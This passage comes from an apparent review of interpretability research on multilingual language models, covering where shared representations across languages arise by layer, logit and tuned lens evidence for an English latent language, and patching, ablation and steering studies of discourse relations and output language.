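If α is 0.2 in the input and 0.8 in the last layer, it is 0.57 at layer 4 of 8. Because α moves steadily from its input value to its last-layer value, the theory rules out a peak in the middle for these networks. Yang and colleagues found the predicted steady rise in small image networks and in the image model DINOv3. Language models that transfer best in the middle must differ from the theory's networks in some relevant way. The theory leaves out attention and any change of task between layers. The division-of-labour account includes such changes of task.

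Yang and colleagues prove that, in networks with one very wide nonlinear hidden layer, two common types of nonlinear function can only weaken a shared direction or leave it unchanged. They tested this on Gemma 4 E2B, a 35-layer language model, by making the last layer's feed-forward network linear. They used 18 translation directions, such as English to Spanish, each with 80 word pairs like "water" and "agua". The average cosine between the pairs' difference vectors rose from 0.207 to 0.242, and it rose for all 18. The average accuracy of probes that told the two languages apart on new words rose from 94.4% to 95.3%. Accuracy fell only for French and Spanish, from 85.0% to 83.8%, a difference of one word out of 80.

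These ablations support the claim about nonlinear functions in a model more complicated than those the proof covers. They don't help explain why intermediate layers might be special, because they cover only the last of the model's 35 layers. They also measure a direction for language, not for a discourse relation such as cause. The difference between Spanish and English looks similar for different words, but a shared direction for cause would have to look similar in different languages.

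### Separating the explanations

| Observation | Division of labour | Compression | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer falls in late layers while same-language accuracy lasts | Fits | Not explained | Not explained |
| Words are hardest to identify in the middle | Fits | Fits | Not explained |
| Probes for syntax and meaning level off at the dimension peak | Not explained | Not explained | Fits |
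| Intermediate layers beat the last in BERT and Mamba | Fits | Doesn't fit, as entropy barely dips | Untested |
| Meaning is poorly separated at 40–60% of the depth | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Not explained |

Division of labour best explains the decline in transfer. Expansion is compatible with that explanation and may describe how the relevant distinctions first become readable. Compression, at least as measured by prompt entropy, looks more like a side effect of one unusual token.

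Training two small models on the same texts in five languages could test this. One would learn to continue each text in its own language, and the other to continue every text in English. If late layers lose their shared directions because they prepare words in the output language, transfer between the input languages should decline near the output of the first model but not of the second. If compression is responsible, transfer should peak at the entropy dip in both. The 12-layer models of Harrasse and colleagues have fewer than 200 million parameters, and two models of that size would be affordable to train.

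In the same models, researchers could suppress the first token's huge hidden state, or force the hidden states at the dimension peak through a narrower layer, and then measure transfer between languages again. Either change could damage the model in general, so the test would be informative only if transfer fell more than accuracy within each language.

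## Do intermediate layers work in English?

Languages may align in the middle layers because multilingual models work there in a concept space close to English, a possibility Eichin and colleagues cite. Most models learn mainly from English text, so a model might convert a Turkish sentence into something English-like, process that, and convert the result back into Turkish. A model's latent language is the language its intermediate states appear to be in. Researchers measure it in several ways and get different results.

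### Decoding words from intermediate layers

A model normally multiplies only its last hidden state by its output matrix *U*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step to the hidden state *h*ₗ of an earlier layer:

*p* = softmax(*U* · norm(*h*ₗ)),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling. The result is the prediction the model would make if it skipped all its remaining layers.

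*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky et al., 2024) applied the logit lens to Llama-2, a 2023 model family whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. One prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, such as "neige" and "雪" (snow). It ends with "fleur" and an opening quotation mark, so the next token should be "花" (flower). In the 32-layer model, the last layer ranks "花" first. In intermediate layers, the top token is "flower", although the prompt contains no English.

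The largest Llama-2 model showed the same detour over its 80 layers:

| Layers | Uncertainty about the next token | More probable version of the word |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 of 80 | About 14 bits | Neither |
| 41–70 of 80 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 of 80 | Low | Chinese |

With 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, pure guessing would give 15 bits, so the logit lens decodes almost nothing from the first half of the layers. (These figures are the entropy of the predicted token, not the prompt entropy used to measure compression.)

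The tuned lens is meant to make earlier layers easier to decode. Before decoding a hidden state *h*ₗ, it multiplies the state by a matrix *A*ₗ and adds an offset *b*ₗ. Researchers train both separately for each layer so that *A*ₗ*h*ₗ + *b*ₗ comes as close as possible to the last layer's hidden state. Wendler and colleagues chose not to use the tuned lens because it can hide the English stage. If a state that resembles "flower" regularly turns into "花" by the last layer, the tuned lens learns to make that conversion itself and decodes the state as "花".

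### A concept space or English words?

Wendler and colleagues think it is too simple to say that the model translates "fleur" into the word "flower" and then translates that into Chinese. They measured how closely a hidden state points towards the output vectors of tokens in general, on a scale where a typical token's own vector scores 100%. The states scored about 20% up to layer 70 of 80 and rose to 30% in the last ten layers. Most of an intermediate state therefore lies in directions that barely affect the next token, and the logit lens can't show what those directions contain.

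One proposal is that the intermediate layers represent concepts. On this account, the state for the concept of a flower is close to the output vectors of all the words that could express it, but closest to that of the English word because the model saw much more English in training. The concepts would therefore be biased towards English, but they would not be English words.

Some of the bias may come from the vocabulary. The researchers chose only single-token Chinese words, but only 13% of their Russian words, 43% of the German and 55% of the French were single tokens. When the task was to repeat a word, the Chinese word became probable at about the same layer as the English one, whereas in the other languages the English word became probable first. A hidden state may be closer to "flower" partly because the vocabulary has one token for that word but only fragments of its Russian equivalent.

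### The semantic hub hypothesis

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) extend the idea beyond translation prompts in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. They named the hypothesis after a neuroscience theory in which one region of the brain combines information from the different senses. They claim that inputs with the same meaning have similar hidden states in the intermediate layers, even if one is a sentence and the other is code, and that the logit lens can decode these states into the language that dominated training.

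For the first claim, they compared the hidden states of the last tokens in 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. They took the cosine similarity of each pair and subtracted the average similarity of sentences that were not translations of each other. The difference was positive, and largest in the middle layers, for two English-dominant models (Llama-2 and Llama-3), the Chinese-dominant Baichuan-2, and BLOOM, which has no dominant language.

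When Llama-3 processed 1,000 passages from the Chinese Wikipedia, the English translation of the next word was more probable than the Chinese word itself from layer 17 to layer 31 of 32. Baichuan-2's intermediate states were closer to Chinese, even when the text was English. In BLOOM no language dominated, and the top tokens were mostly meaningless symbols.

BLOOM's intermediate layers represent translations similarly, but their states don't decode as English or any other language. A model can evidently have a representation space shared across languages without having a latent language.

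Wu and colleagues found similar patterns for other kinds of input. The hidden states for "5+3" resembled those for "five plus three". At commas in Python lists, the logit lens gave "and" a higher probability than "or" or "not", even though "and" would be ungrammatical there. They also compared sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with logical formulas stating who sold what to whom. Each sentence was more similar to the correct formula than to one with the two names swapped, so shared words can't explain the match. BLOOM did little better than chance on this stricter test. Studies of discourse relations need a similar control, since "he passed because he studied" and "he studied because he passed" contain the same words.

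To test whether the shared space affects what a model writes, researchers subtracted the hidden state for "Bad" from the one for "Good" and added the difference to an intermediate layer while Llama-3 continued Spanish or Chinese texts. The continuations became more positive, and the English pair worked about as well as the Spanish or Chinese equivalent. In another test, they took sums like "4=1+3" and shifted the hidden state after the plus sign by the difference between the representations of two English number words. In up to roughly 90% of cases, the model wrote the smaller number and then corrected for it, as in "4=1+2+1".

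These interventions show that English can influence how a model processes other kinds of input. They don't show that the shared space is closer to English, because English and Spanish vectors would work equally well in a completely neutral space too. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) report more direct evidence of a bias towards English in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*. They steered four larger models towards 72 target words, such as "animal", and vectors computed from English sentences generally worked better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. They conclude that the space is not universal. But the models know English best, and most English words are a single token, so English sentences may give a cleaner estimate of a direction that all the languages share. The vectors for one topic in different languages had cosine similarities of about 0.8, which is consistent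 with either explanation.

### One hidden state, three answers

A hidden state can decode as English and still lie among the states that Turkish text produces. Suppose a model is processing a Turkish sentence whose next word is "çiçek" (flower), and its hidden states have two components, the first for the concept and the second for the language. At some intermediate layer, the state is (2, 4), while states from English text centre on (2, 0) and states from Turkish text on (2, 5). The output vectors are (2, 0) for "flower" and (1, 0.2) for "çiçek", so the English word is more strongly tied to the concept. The state's dot product is 4 with "flower" and 2.8 with "çiçek", so it decodes as the English word even though it is closer to the Turkish centre.

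Without rescaling, the logit lens gives "flower" a score of 2 × 2 + 0 × 4 = 4 and "çiçek" a score of 1 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.8. If these are the only two options, "flower" has a probability of 77%. If the remaining layers usually multiply the second component by four, a tuned lens learns to do the same and turns the state into (2, 16). "Flower" still scores 4, but "çiçek" now scores 5.2, so the Turkish word has a probability of 77%. Measured by distance instead of word scores, the state is 1 away from the Turkish centre and 4 away from the English one.

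| Method | What it estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The word the model would produce if it stopped here | English, 77% |
| Tuned lens | The word the model will probably produce in the end | Turkish, 77% |
| Distance to typical states | The language of texts that produce such states | Turkish, over 99% |

(The last figure assumes that each language's states scatter around their centre with a standard deviation of 1.) All three calculations are correct, but only the first would lead anyone to say that the model works in English.

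### Do the methods disagree in real models?

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared the three methods on the same hidden states, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. Their distance-based method is a Gaussian mixture model. For every layer, they fitted one bell-shaped distribution to the hidden states of each language, using at most 100 texts per language. The probability that a new state *h* belongs to language *k* is then

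*q*(*k*) = *N*(*h*; *μ*ₖ, Σₖ) / Σⱼ *N*(*h*; *μ*ⱼ, Σⱼ),

where *μ*ₖ is the average state for language *k*, Σₖ describes how its states scatter and *N* is the height of the bell curve at *h*. The sum in the denominator runs over all the candidate languages *j*.

The first experiment used the earlier design, in which a prompt has a known answer and the logit lens can compare the probabilities of that answer's translations. Llama-2-7B often gave English a high probability even when it was translating between two other languages. English was less prominent in Aya-23-8B and least prominent in Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three.

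Ordinary text has no single correct next word to compare across languages. Bayazit and colleagues therefore took exam questions in ten languages other than English, generated short continuations from each intermediate layer with either the logit lens or the tuned lens, and used a separate program to identify the language of the continuations. In the second half of the layers, the logit lens gave English a large share of the probability, while the tuned lens and the mixture model favoured the language of the question. The gap between the logit lens and the mixture model was widest at 50–75% of the depth and in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1-8B. In Apertus, both methods gave English little probability.

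They also compared the mixture model with the logit lens at ten points in the training of OLMo-2 and Apertus, two models with public checkpoints, between 210 billion and about 4 trillion tokens. The two methods rarely gave the same language at any stage. Further training to follow instructions made little difference, and neither did the subject of the questions.

This disagreement isn't very informative in the early layers, where the logit lens decodes almost nothing, so the program has to identify the language of near-random tokens. The disagreement at 50–75% of the depth is more serious, because earlier studies found English there.

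The mixture model is also biased, because its labels come from the language of the input, which can stay recognisable even when the languages share their concepts. It therefore can't refute the idea that the concept space is closer to English. Its results don't always favour the input language, though. In Aya-23-8B, it temporarily placed many more texts in other languages among the English states, so the English bias isn't purely a product of decoding. In Apertus, almost all of its wrong answers were languages other than English.

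The mixture model's confidence also varied with depth. In Llama-2 and Aya-23, it fell sharply near the start and recovered in the middle-to-late layers. It stayed low until the late layers in Apertus and was high in almost all layers of OLMo-2. Bayazit and colleagues interpret low confidence as mixing between languages, but Kim and Lee's linear probes could identify the language in nearly every layer of the models they tested. A linear probe can ignore directions that vary for reasons other than language, whereas the mixture model's bell curves include them. Low confidence may therefore mean that the model still represents the language, but that language accounts for less of the variation.

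Bayazit and colleagues don't claim to show which method is right, and they can't, because there is no independent way to know a model's latent language. Their results do show that the logit lens alone isn't proof that a model works in English.

### Does English have to dominate training?

Varying the share of English in a model's training text is a more direct way to study the role of English. Harrasse and colleagues did this with their 12-layer models and found shared middle layers whether English made up 90% of the text or none of it. They extracted the models' features with cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature takes input at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. They could then trace a predicted word back through the features that contributed most to it.

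In the model trained on 90% English, they traced how it completes "I prefer drinking tea to drinking" and its equivalents in the other four languages, where the next word should name a drink. In all five languages, the prediction depended on groups of middle-layer features that respond to several languages. They found similar groups for days of the week and for opposites. In some cases the 90% model had no group of English features in its late layers, which suggests that it doesn't always go through English to reach a meaning.

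Prepositions were an exception. The next word after "It was a piece" is "of", and the next word after the French "J'ai bu une tasse" ("I drank a cup") is "de". In these examples, the models relied mostly on language-specific features, regardless of how much of their training data was English.

The contrast rests on two preposition sentences, and the researchers grouped the features by hand. Predictability could also explain the contrast. "Of" follows "a piece" so often that a model can learn the phrase without representing its meaning, while naming a second drink requires knowing what tea is. A preposition with several plausible alternatives, such as "under" in "the cat hid under the table", would be a fairer comparison.

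Harrasse and colleagues also report that the overlap between language-specific features and English ones rises with the share of English, from about 77% at the lowest share to 84% at the highest. These figures, which would suggest that the other languages converge on English, don't fit the paper's definition of a language-specific feature. A feature counts as French if at least half of the texts that activate it are French, so it could count as both French and English only if exactly half were French and half were English. An overlap of 77% must come from some other calculation.

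Larger models show a similar contrast between kinds of words. Schut and colleagues had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared among the tokens the logit lens decoded. For Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but in Llama-3.1-70B and Aya-23-35B, prepositions and words like "the" seldom did. Part of this difference may come from the method, because many small words, such as French "du" ("of the"), have no one-word English equivalent.

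### What this suggests for connectives

Neither study tested whether models represent connectives such as "because" and "although" in a form shared across languages. The closest evidence is one sentence from Schut and colleagues. Llama-3.1-70B wrote the Dutch word "en" ("and") without the English word appearing in earlier layers, although the sentence's noun and verb did appear there in English. What follows is therefore an inference.

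Connectives are grammatical words, like prepositions, but many carry as much meaning as a noun. "And" often follows from the structure of a sentence, so a model may well choose it with language-specific features. To choose between "because" and "although", a model has to relate the meanings of two clauses. Models therefore probably use shared features to work out the relation and language-specific ones to choose the connective. Turkish gives a reason to expect this division, since it can express a cause either with "çünkü", much as English does with "because", or with a special verb form followed by "için". A model can't produce the second construction by translating an English connective word for word.

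If this is right, the logit lens could fail to detect "because" before "çünkü" even in a model that represents causes identically in both languages. Also, the lens decodes a word that the model is about to write, whereas a discourse probe predicts the relation after the model has processed both clauses. By then the next token may have nothing to do with the relation, and the relation may lie in directions that the output matrix filters out.

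### What "English-like" can mean

The claim that intermediate layers are English-like has at least four meanings, and the evidence for them varies.

| Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The output matrix turns the states into English words | Strong for Llama-2 and Llama-3, weaker for more multilingual models, absent in BLOOM |
| The states lie among those of English text | Temporarily common in Aya-23-8B, rare in Apertus |
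| English examples give the most effective vectors | Yes for Schut and colleagues, no clear advantage for Wu and colleagues |
| The model translates its input into English words and works with those | Little support, as the states differ greatly from word vectors |

The first meaning needs a further qualification because Baichuan-2's states decode as Chinese. The effect probably depends on which language dominates training rather than on anything specific to English. Patching experiments can address the separate question of whether models also default to English when they have to choose an output language.

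A discourse probe can work even if all four claims are false. To transfer from English to Turkish, it needs only a direction for the relation that both languages share. Such a direction can exist in a model whose states decode as English, Chinese or meaningless symbols. If Turkish states lie closer to English ones, the main benefit is that the probe's cut-off may need less adjustment.

Under the third meaning, English examples should give the cleanest estimate of a shared direction, so probes trained on English should transfer better than probes trained on the same number of examples in another language. The existing results don't show this. The Portuguese discourse probe did better on Thai than the English one, and the Japanese inference probes transferred well to European languages, although annotation frameworks and surface cues may explain both results.

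Conversion into English is also a weaker explanation for the results of the central discourse study than for those of most others. Eichin and colleagues measured their layer-wise curves on Aya-23-35B, the model in which Schut and colleagues found the fewest words passing through English. If the model's languages do align in the middle layers, a shared representation is a more likely cause than conversion into English.

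## Does the model use the information that a probe finds?

A neural network can represent a property that is useless for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) with networks that learned to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one experiment, they trained only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help a network choose an answer. A probe could still tell past from present in one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same kind of network trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs.

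Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. Whether tense was useful in training again made almost no difference.

They also built an artificial task in which a network had to determine whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" had nothing to do with the answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. The probe did worse on smaller networks, which suggests that networks with spare capacity keep information the task doesn't require.

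Language models have far more capacity than these networks, but predicting the next token is also a much broader task. Almost any property of a text helps with it at some point. For discourse relations, it is therefore useful to ask more narrowly whether a model's choice between "passed" and "failed" after "He studied hard, yet he" depends on the relation that a probe can read.

### Patching, ablation and steering

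To answer such questions, researchers change a model's internal values and look at what it then writes. Suppose a hidden state has two components. The first is positive for cause and negative for contrast, and the second represents the topic. A causal text about an exam produces the state (3, 1), and a contrastive text about the weather produces (−3, 4). These are four ways to change the first state:

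| Intervention | New state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the whole state | (−3, 4) | Changes the relation and the topic |
| Patching one direction | (−3, 1) | Changes only the relation |
| Ablating the direction | (0, 1) | Removes the relation |
| Steering by −10 | (−7, 1) | Changes the relation, but overshoots |

Activation patching copies a value from another run, the donor. Ablation removes a value, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. Steering adds a vector. If *d* is a direction of length 1 and *μ* is the average hidden state, the last three rows follow from

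patching one direction: *h* + ((*h*_donor − *h*) · *d*) *d*

ablation: *h* − ((*h* − *μ*) · *d*) *d*

steering: *h* + *αd*.

Researchers often measure a patch's effect using the difference between the model's raw scores for two possible next words. Suppose "passed" scores 4 points lower than "failed" in the original text with "yet", and 6 points higher in the donor text with "so". If a patch changes the difference from −4 to +1, the difference has moved (1 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 50% of the way to the donor text's difference.

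Patching a whole state can mislead because it transfers everything the donor run stored there. At the last layer, patching the last token's state always makes the model predict the donor's next word, whatever the state represents. A patch that has no effect is also ambiguous, because other tokens may still hold the original information.

Ablation can lower performance simply by damaging the model, so researchers compare it with removing random components of the same size. Ablating a component that the model uses may also leave performance unchanged if another component supplies the same information. Steering can push a state far outside its normal range, as in the table. Steering along a direction can therefore change the output even if the model does not normally rely on that direction.

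Patching every connection in a model one at a time takes a very long time. Many studies therefore use attribution patching, which estimates each effect as

(donor value − original value) · gradient,

where the gradient is the rate at which the output score changes with that value. Two forward runs and one backward pass give estimates for all connections at once, though the estimates are reliable only where the score changes roughly in a straight line.

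### Which connections in GPT-2 respond to a connective?

Miao and Kan (2025) applied this method to GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer English model from 2019, in *Discursive Circuits*. The model has to choose between two continuations of a prompt. It should choose "he goes to the canteen" after "Bob is hungry, so" and "the canteen is closed" after "Bob is hungry, but". Only the connective differs between the prompts, so any change in the answer must come from it.

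The researchers ranked the connections between the model's attention heads and feed-forward networks by estimated effect. They then copied the values on the highest-ranked connections from the run with the original connective into the run with the altered one. Copying about 200 connections, by their count roughly 0.2% of the model, restored an average of around 90% of the model's preference for the original continuation across 13 PDTB relations. Copying randomly chosen connections restored almost none of it until about 1,000 were included.

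A small part of the model can therefore carry the influence of the connective to the answer. It is less clear whether this part specialises in discourse. For comparison, Miao and Kan tested the connections that the model uses to complete "John and Mary went to a bar. Mary gave a beer to" with "John". These restored about 50% of the preference, although they shared only about 20 connections with the discourse circuits. The circuits for different relations also shared 80 to 120 of their top 200 connections. Some of the shared connections may simply help the model pick one of two options in a prompt.

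GPT-2 couldn't do the task at first. Even after some training on the prompt format, it got 46% of the original items and 58% of the altered ones right, where guessing would give 50%. Miao and Kan then fine-tuned it on separate items of the same kind, which raised both figures to 80%. This fine-tuning may have partly produced the circuits, so we can't use them to confirm what a probe finds in an unmodified model.

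Circuits built from PDTB texts also worked on RST and SDRT corpora, where 200 connections did nearly as well as circuits built for those corpora. Miao and Kan suggest that the model may have one representation of discourse relations for all frameworks. But they had first matched every RST and SDRT relation to a PDTB relation and its connective. An SDRT Explanation, for example, was also tested as a choice of what follows "because". The test did not involve the frameworks' different labels or rules, so the result mainly shows that the circuits work on other kinds of text, including chat from a board game.

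To find out what the layers contribute, Miao and Kan compared the discourse circuits with circuits for five simpler cues, such as negation and synonyms. In the lower layers, no connections were unique to the discourse circuits. The connections that were unique to them mostly started in layers 8 to 16 of 24 and ended in layers 10 to 20. Miao and Kan call these higher layers, but most of them are in the middle half of the model.

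### "So" and "yet" in Llama 3

Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, used both patching and probes on the same kind of sentence, which makes their study the most direct comparison of the two for discourse. They tested two 32-layer models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, in versions that their developers had trained to follow instructions. The models had to fill a gap with "able" or "unable":

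- "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam."
- "John studied hard, yet he was ___ to pass the exam."

A model could solve these two by linking "so" to "able". Bhattacharyya and Wein therefore added sentences such as "She breaks rules, so she was unable to join the team", where the link is reversed, and versions with "not", which reverse it again. Without fine-tuning for the task or examples in the prompt, Llama reached an F1 of 0.96 and Mistral 0.80.

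Patching the early to middle layers at the connective ("so" or "yet") changed Llama's answer. Patching at the last token of the prompt changed the answer only from the middle layers onwards, with the flip at around layer 15 of 32. These results suggest that information leaves the connective early and reaches the last token about halfway through the layers.

Bhattacharyya and Wein conclude that the early layers encode the local relation at the connective, but the patches don't establish this. After the first layer, the hidden state of "so" still mostly represents the word "so", and replacing it with the state of "yet" is much like changing the word in the sentence. The output would change even if the model didn't compute the relation until many layers later.

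They also write that patching can't reverse the decision in the higher layers. This may be true of patching the output of individual attention layers, but it can't be true of patching the last token's full hidden state. At the last layer, that state alone determines the next word, so patching it must transfer the donor's answer.

The answer also changes along with the relation, so when a patch from the "yet" sentence makes the model write "unable", the state may have carried the contrast or just the word "unable". A different donor sentence could distinguish these possibilities. "She breaks rules, so she was" leads to "unable" but expresses a cause, like "John studied hard, so he was". If patching in its state at layer 15 makes the model write that John was unable to pass, the state carries the answer rather than the relation.

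Each probe predicted "able" or "unable" from a single attention head. At the last token, most heads after layer 11 of 32 gave high accuracy, and several in layers 13 and 14 gave close to perfect accuracy. This agrees well with the flip at around layer 15. At the connective, the best heads were mostly in layers 8 to 16, but two heads in layer 3 also gave nearly perfect accuracy. Luck can't easily explain these results, even with only 30 test items and 1,024 heads, because a guessing probe would get at least 27 of 30 right about four times in a million.

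The role of the heads in layer 3 is less clear. Bhattacharyya and Wein also measured which word each layer's attention output directly favours at the end of the prompt. Layer 3 tended to favour "unable" whether or not that was correct. Its heads might still contribute indirectly by supplying information to later layers, but the near-perfect accuracy of the probes on these heads doesn't show that they do.

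The important connections also depended on the prompt. Of the top 1,000 connections in a prompt without examples, 51% were in the top 1,000 when the prompt included examples. For sentences with negative verbs, the overlap was 34%. A circuit therefore describes how a model handles a particular kind of prompt, and some of its connections may have little to do with the relation.

### Do languages share causal features for grammar?

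Both discourse studies used only English. For evidence that several languages depend on the same internal values, we have to turn to grammar.

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied 23 languages in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, a smaller relative of the model in the central discourse study. They trained probes for properties such as gender, number and tense, and sparse autoencoders, which break each hidden state into many features, only a few of them active. They examined only layer 16 of 32, so the results don't show whether languages share more in other layers.

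Among the 32 features that most influenced the probe for each property and language, the overlap between languages was as high as 50%. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages lowered the probes' accuracy in Llama to 61% on average. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%.

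These ablations show what the probes depend on. The probes failed without the features, as expected, because Brinkmann and colleagues had chosen features that influenced the probes. The model itself might not depend on those features.

In a second experiment, Brinkmann and colleagues tested the model's own output by setting a single feature to an unusually high or low value while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the translation as intended, for example from present to past tense, and rarely affected other grammatical properties. For some properties, changing one feature wasn't enough, and some settings produced nonsense. The researchers had to adjust how strongly they changed the feature for each property and language. They also noticed that some features with a strong effect on a probe had much less effect on the model's output, although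 they didn't measure this systematically.

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that controls the model's output in one language, then tested the same direction in another. Instead of a probe, they used distributed alignment search. This method patches one direction, as in the toy example, and learns that direction by gradient descent so that swapping two sentences' values along it also swaps the model's predictions. For example, "James lied because" should continue with "he" and "Mary lied because" with "she". A direction learned from such English pairs might then change the model's prediction from "lui" to "lei" in Italian.

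The experiments covered four models, 15 languages and three constructions. Directions transferred more between languages than to unrelated constructions or random labels. Transfer was also stronger between languages with similar syntax. This held at all nine sentence positions tested.

A direction might transfer because it represents a particular word and its translations, such as "he" and "lui", rather than a grammatical property. To rule this out, Boguraev and colleagues tested some directions on new words that depend on the same property. They couldn't do this for gender because no suitable words exist across the languages, so the gender results are less certain than those for number. They also report that the amount of training data in a language has little effect on transfer, but for gender the correlation between the two was 0.72, across only a handful of languages.

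Swaps worked in early layers at the start of a sentence, in middle layers at the middle positions and in late layers at the last position, and they transferred between languages in all three cases. Sharing was therefore not limited to the middle layers, and a peak there may partly reflect which token a researcher examines.

### When does a model settle on a language and a meaning?

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used patching to separate what a model will write from the language it will write in. They chose sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another. It might do well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. They then copied the hidden state of the prompt's last token, one layer at a time, from a successful run into the failing run.

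They compared three donors. The matched donor came from the successful translation of the same sentence, and the shuffled donor came from a successful translation of a different sentence. The mean donor was the average over all successful runs. If only the matched donor helps, the state must contain information about that sentence. If all three help equally, it contains more general information, such as which language to write in.

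Their main model was Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. When the successful run translated into English, patches before layer 15 did almost nothing. A patch with the matched donor raised the output's similarity to the correct English translation by 8.0 points on a 100-point scale at layer 15, and by 28.5 points at layer 16. The gains were 7.8 and 28.5 points with the shuffled donor, and 5.8 and 31.8 with the mean. The content of the donor sentence made little difference, so these states must have carried a general signal to write English.

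Content began to matter one layer later, at layer 17. If both runs translated into the same language, a matched patch there improved the translation by 1.8 points, while a shuffled patch made it 2.4 points worse. The effect was much larger in a reading test, which used multiple-choice questions that the model got right in one language and usually wrong in another. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean donors, it stayed near 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing among four options.

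Two other models went through the same stages in the same order. The table gives the layer at which each stage began:

| Model (layers) | Switch to English | Content | Other target languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (34) | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (32) | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | 13 | 14 | 24 |

In Llama, the switch to English was gradual, from layer 10 to layer 13, and by layer 13 the matched donor already had a very small advantage.

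The word "content" is too strong for what the reading test shows. The correct answer was the letter A, B, C or D, and was the same in both languages, so a state that contained only the letter would have raised accuracy as much as one that contained the meaning of the passage. The translation test avoids this problem, but the gain was small and could have come from the first word of the correct translation.

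The last stage is also uncertain. Copying a state from a translation into Swedish made the model write Swedish instead of Norwegian in at most 12% of cases, compared with 8% for Ukrainian and Russian. The switch worked more often between languages with different scripts, at 44% for Khmer and Chinese. A minority of outputs therefore began to change at layer 24. For most outputs, the choice between related languages probably depended on other tokens, including those that named the target language in the prompt.

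Qian and Scherrer call the first stage an "English default", but their donor prompts asked for English. The patches therefore show when a request for English becomes transferable. They don't show that the model would default to English without such a request.

### Can researchers steer the output language?

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) provides better evidence about defaults. The study found a direction that separates the hidden states of two languages at each layer, then added it to the states of seven models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Adding it at layer 18 of 24 in Qwen3.5-2B raised the share of Chinese characters in the output from almost nothing to 99%. A random vector of the same size raised it to only 3%.

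Steering towards English succeeded more often than steering away from it in all eight comparisons between English and another language. In Qwen3.5-9B, 83% of outputs were in the desired language without becoming repetitive when steering towards English, compared with 7% when steering towards Chinese. Between Chinese and Spanish, neither direction had a consistent advantage.

Srivastav ablated the direction while Qwen3.5-2B was writing Chinese. Ablating it at early and middle layers had little effect, but ablating it at the last layer cut the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 18%, and the model mostly wrote English. This suggests that English is the fallback when the signal for another language is missing. However, the result is about the choice of output words, and doesn't mean that the model was working in English before that.

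The best layers for steering varied between models and language pairs, and no layer was best in every case. Steering Qwen3.5-2B from English into Chinese worked best in layers 17 to 23 of 24, while steering it from Chinese into English worked across many more layers.

The study also shows that steering can seem to succeed when it has broken the model. Strong steering made Qwen3.5-2B write only Chinese on a set of science questions, but none of its outputs contained a valid answer. With moderate steering, the model reasoned in Chinese in 98% of its outputs, and accuracy fell from 92% without steering to 80.5%. Most of that loss came from answers in the wrong format. Across models, strong steering usually began to cause repetition or similar failures about three quarters of the way through the layers.

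Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had less success in *When Language Representations Interact*. They calculated language directions from the output vectors of translated words, such as an English noun and its French equivalent. Adding these directions changed the next-token scores but gave only limited control over the text that the models wrote, so a change in scores doesn't guarantee a change in the finished text. Srivastav's directions may have worked better because they came from the hidden states of whole sentences.

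### Do translation and other tasks share components?

If a model uses representations that languages share, some of its components should matter both for translation and for tasks in a single language. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B. They used attribution patching to find attention heads that make a correct translation more likely when the model is given the matching source sentence.

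The most influential heads were in layers 13 and 14 of 32 in Llama and layers 15 to 20 of 32 in Aya. Many were the same across languages. Some of Llama's heads ranked in the top 20 for all 56 translation directions between eight languages.

Brinton and colleagues then replaced the output of the ten most helpful heads for each target language with its average. Translation quality fell in all eight languages, about twice as much as when they did this to random heads from the same layers. The models also became worse at separating right from wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in a single language. Their judgments about whether a sentence is grammatical worsened less.

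About half of the damage to translation would thus have occurred with random heads. The rest shows that the selected heads do more than translate, but it doesn't prove that they hold a language-neutral meaning. Both translation and question answering require the model to bring information from earlier text to the last token. A head that does this could be important for both tasks even if the information it carries has a different form in each language.

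Two other results are less direct evidence of shared components. A simple formula that adds one number for the source language and one for the target explains 93% of the variation in Llama's translation scores, which leaves little to be explained by links between particular languages. Training Llama on ordinary text, mostly in Xhosa, also raised its Xhosa-to-English score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, from 16.8 to 24.8, while training on translated sentences raised it to 24.9. In a smaller Aya model, ordinary text produced 73% of the gain that translated sentences did.

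### Where do interventions and probes agree?

Several studies used the same version of Llama or a close relative, so we can compare their layers directly:

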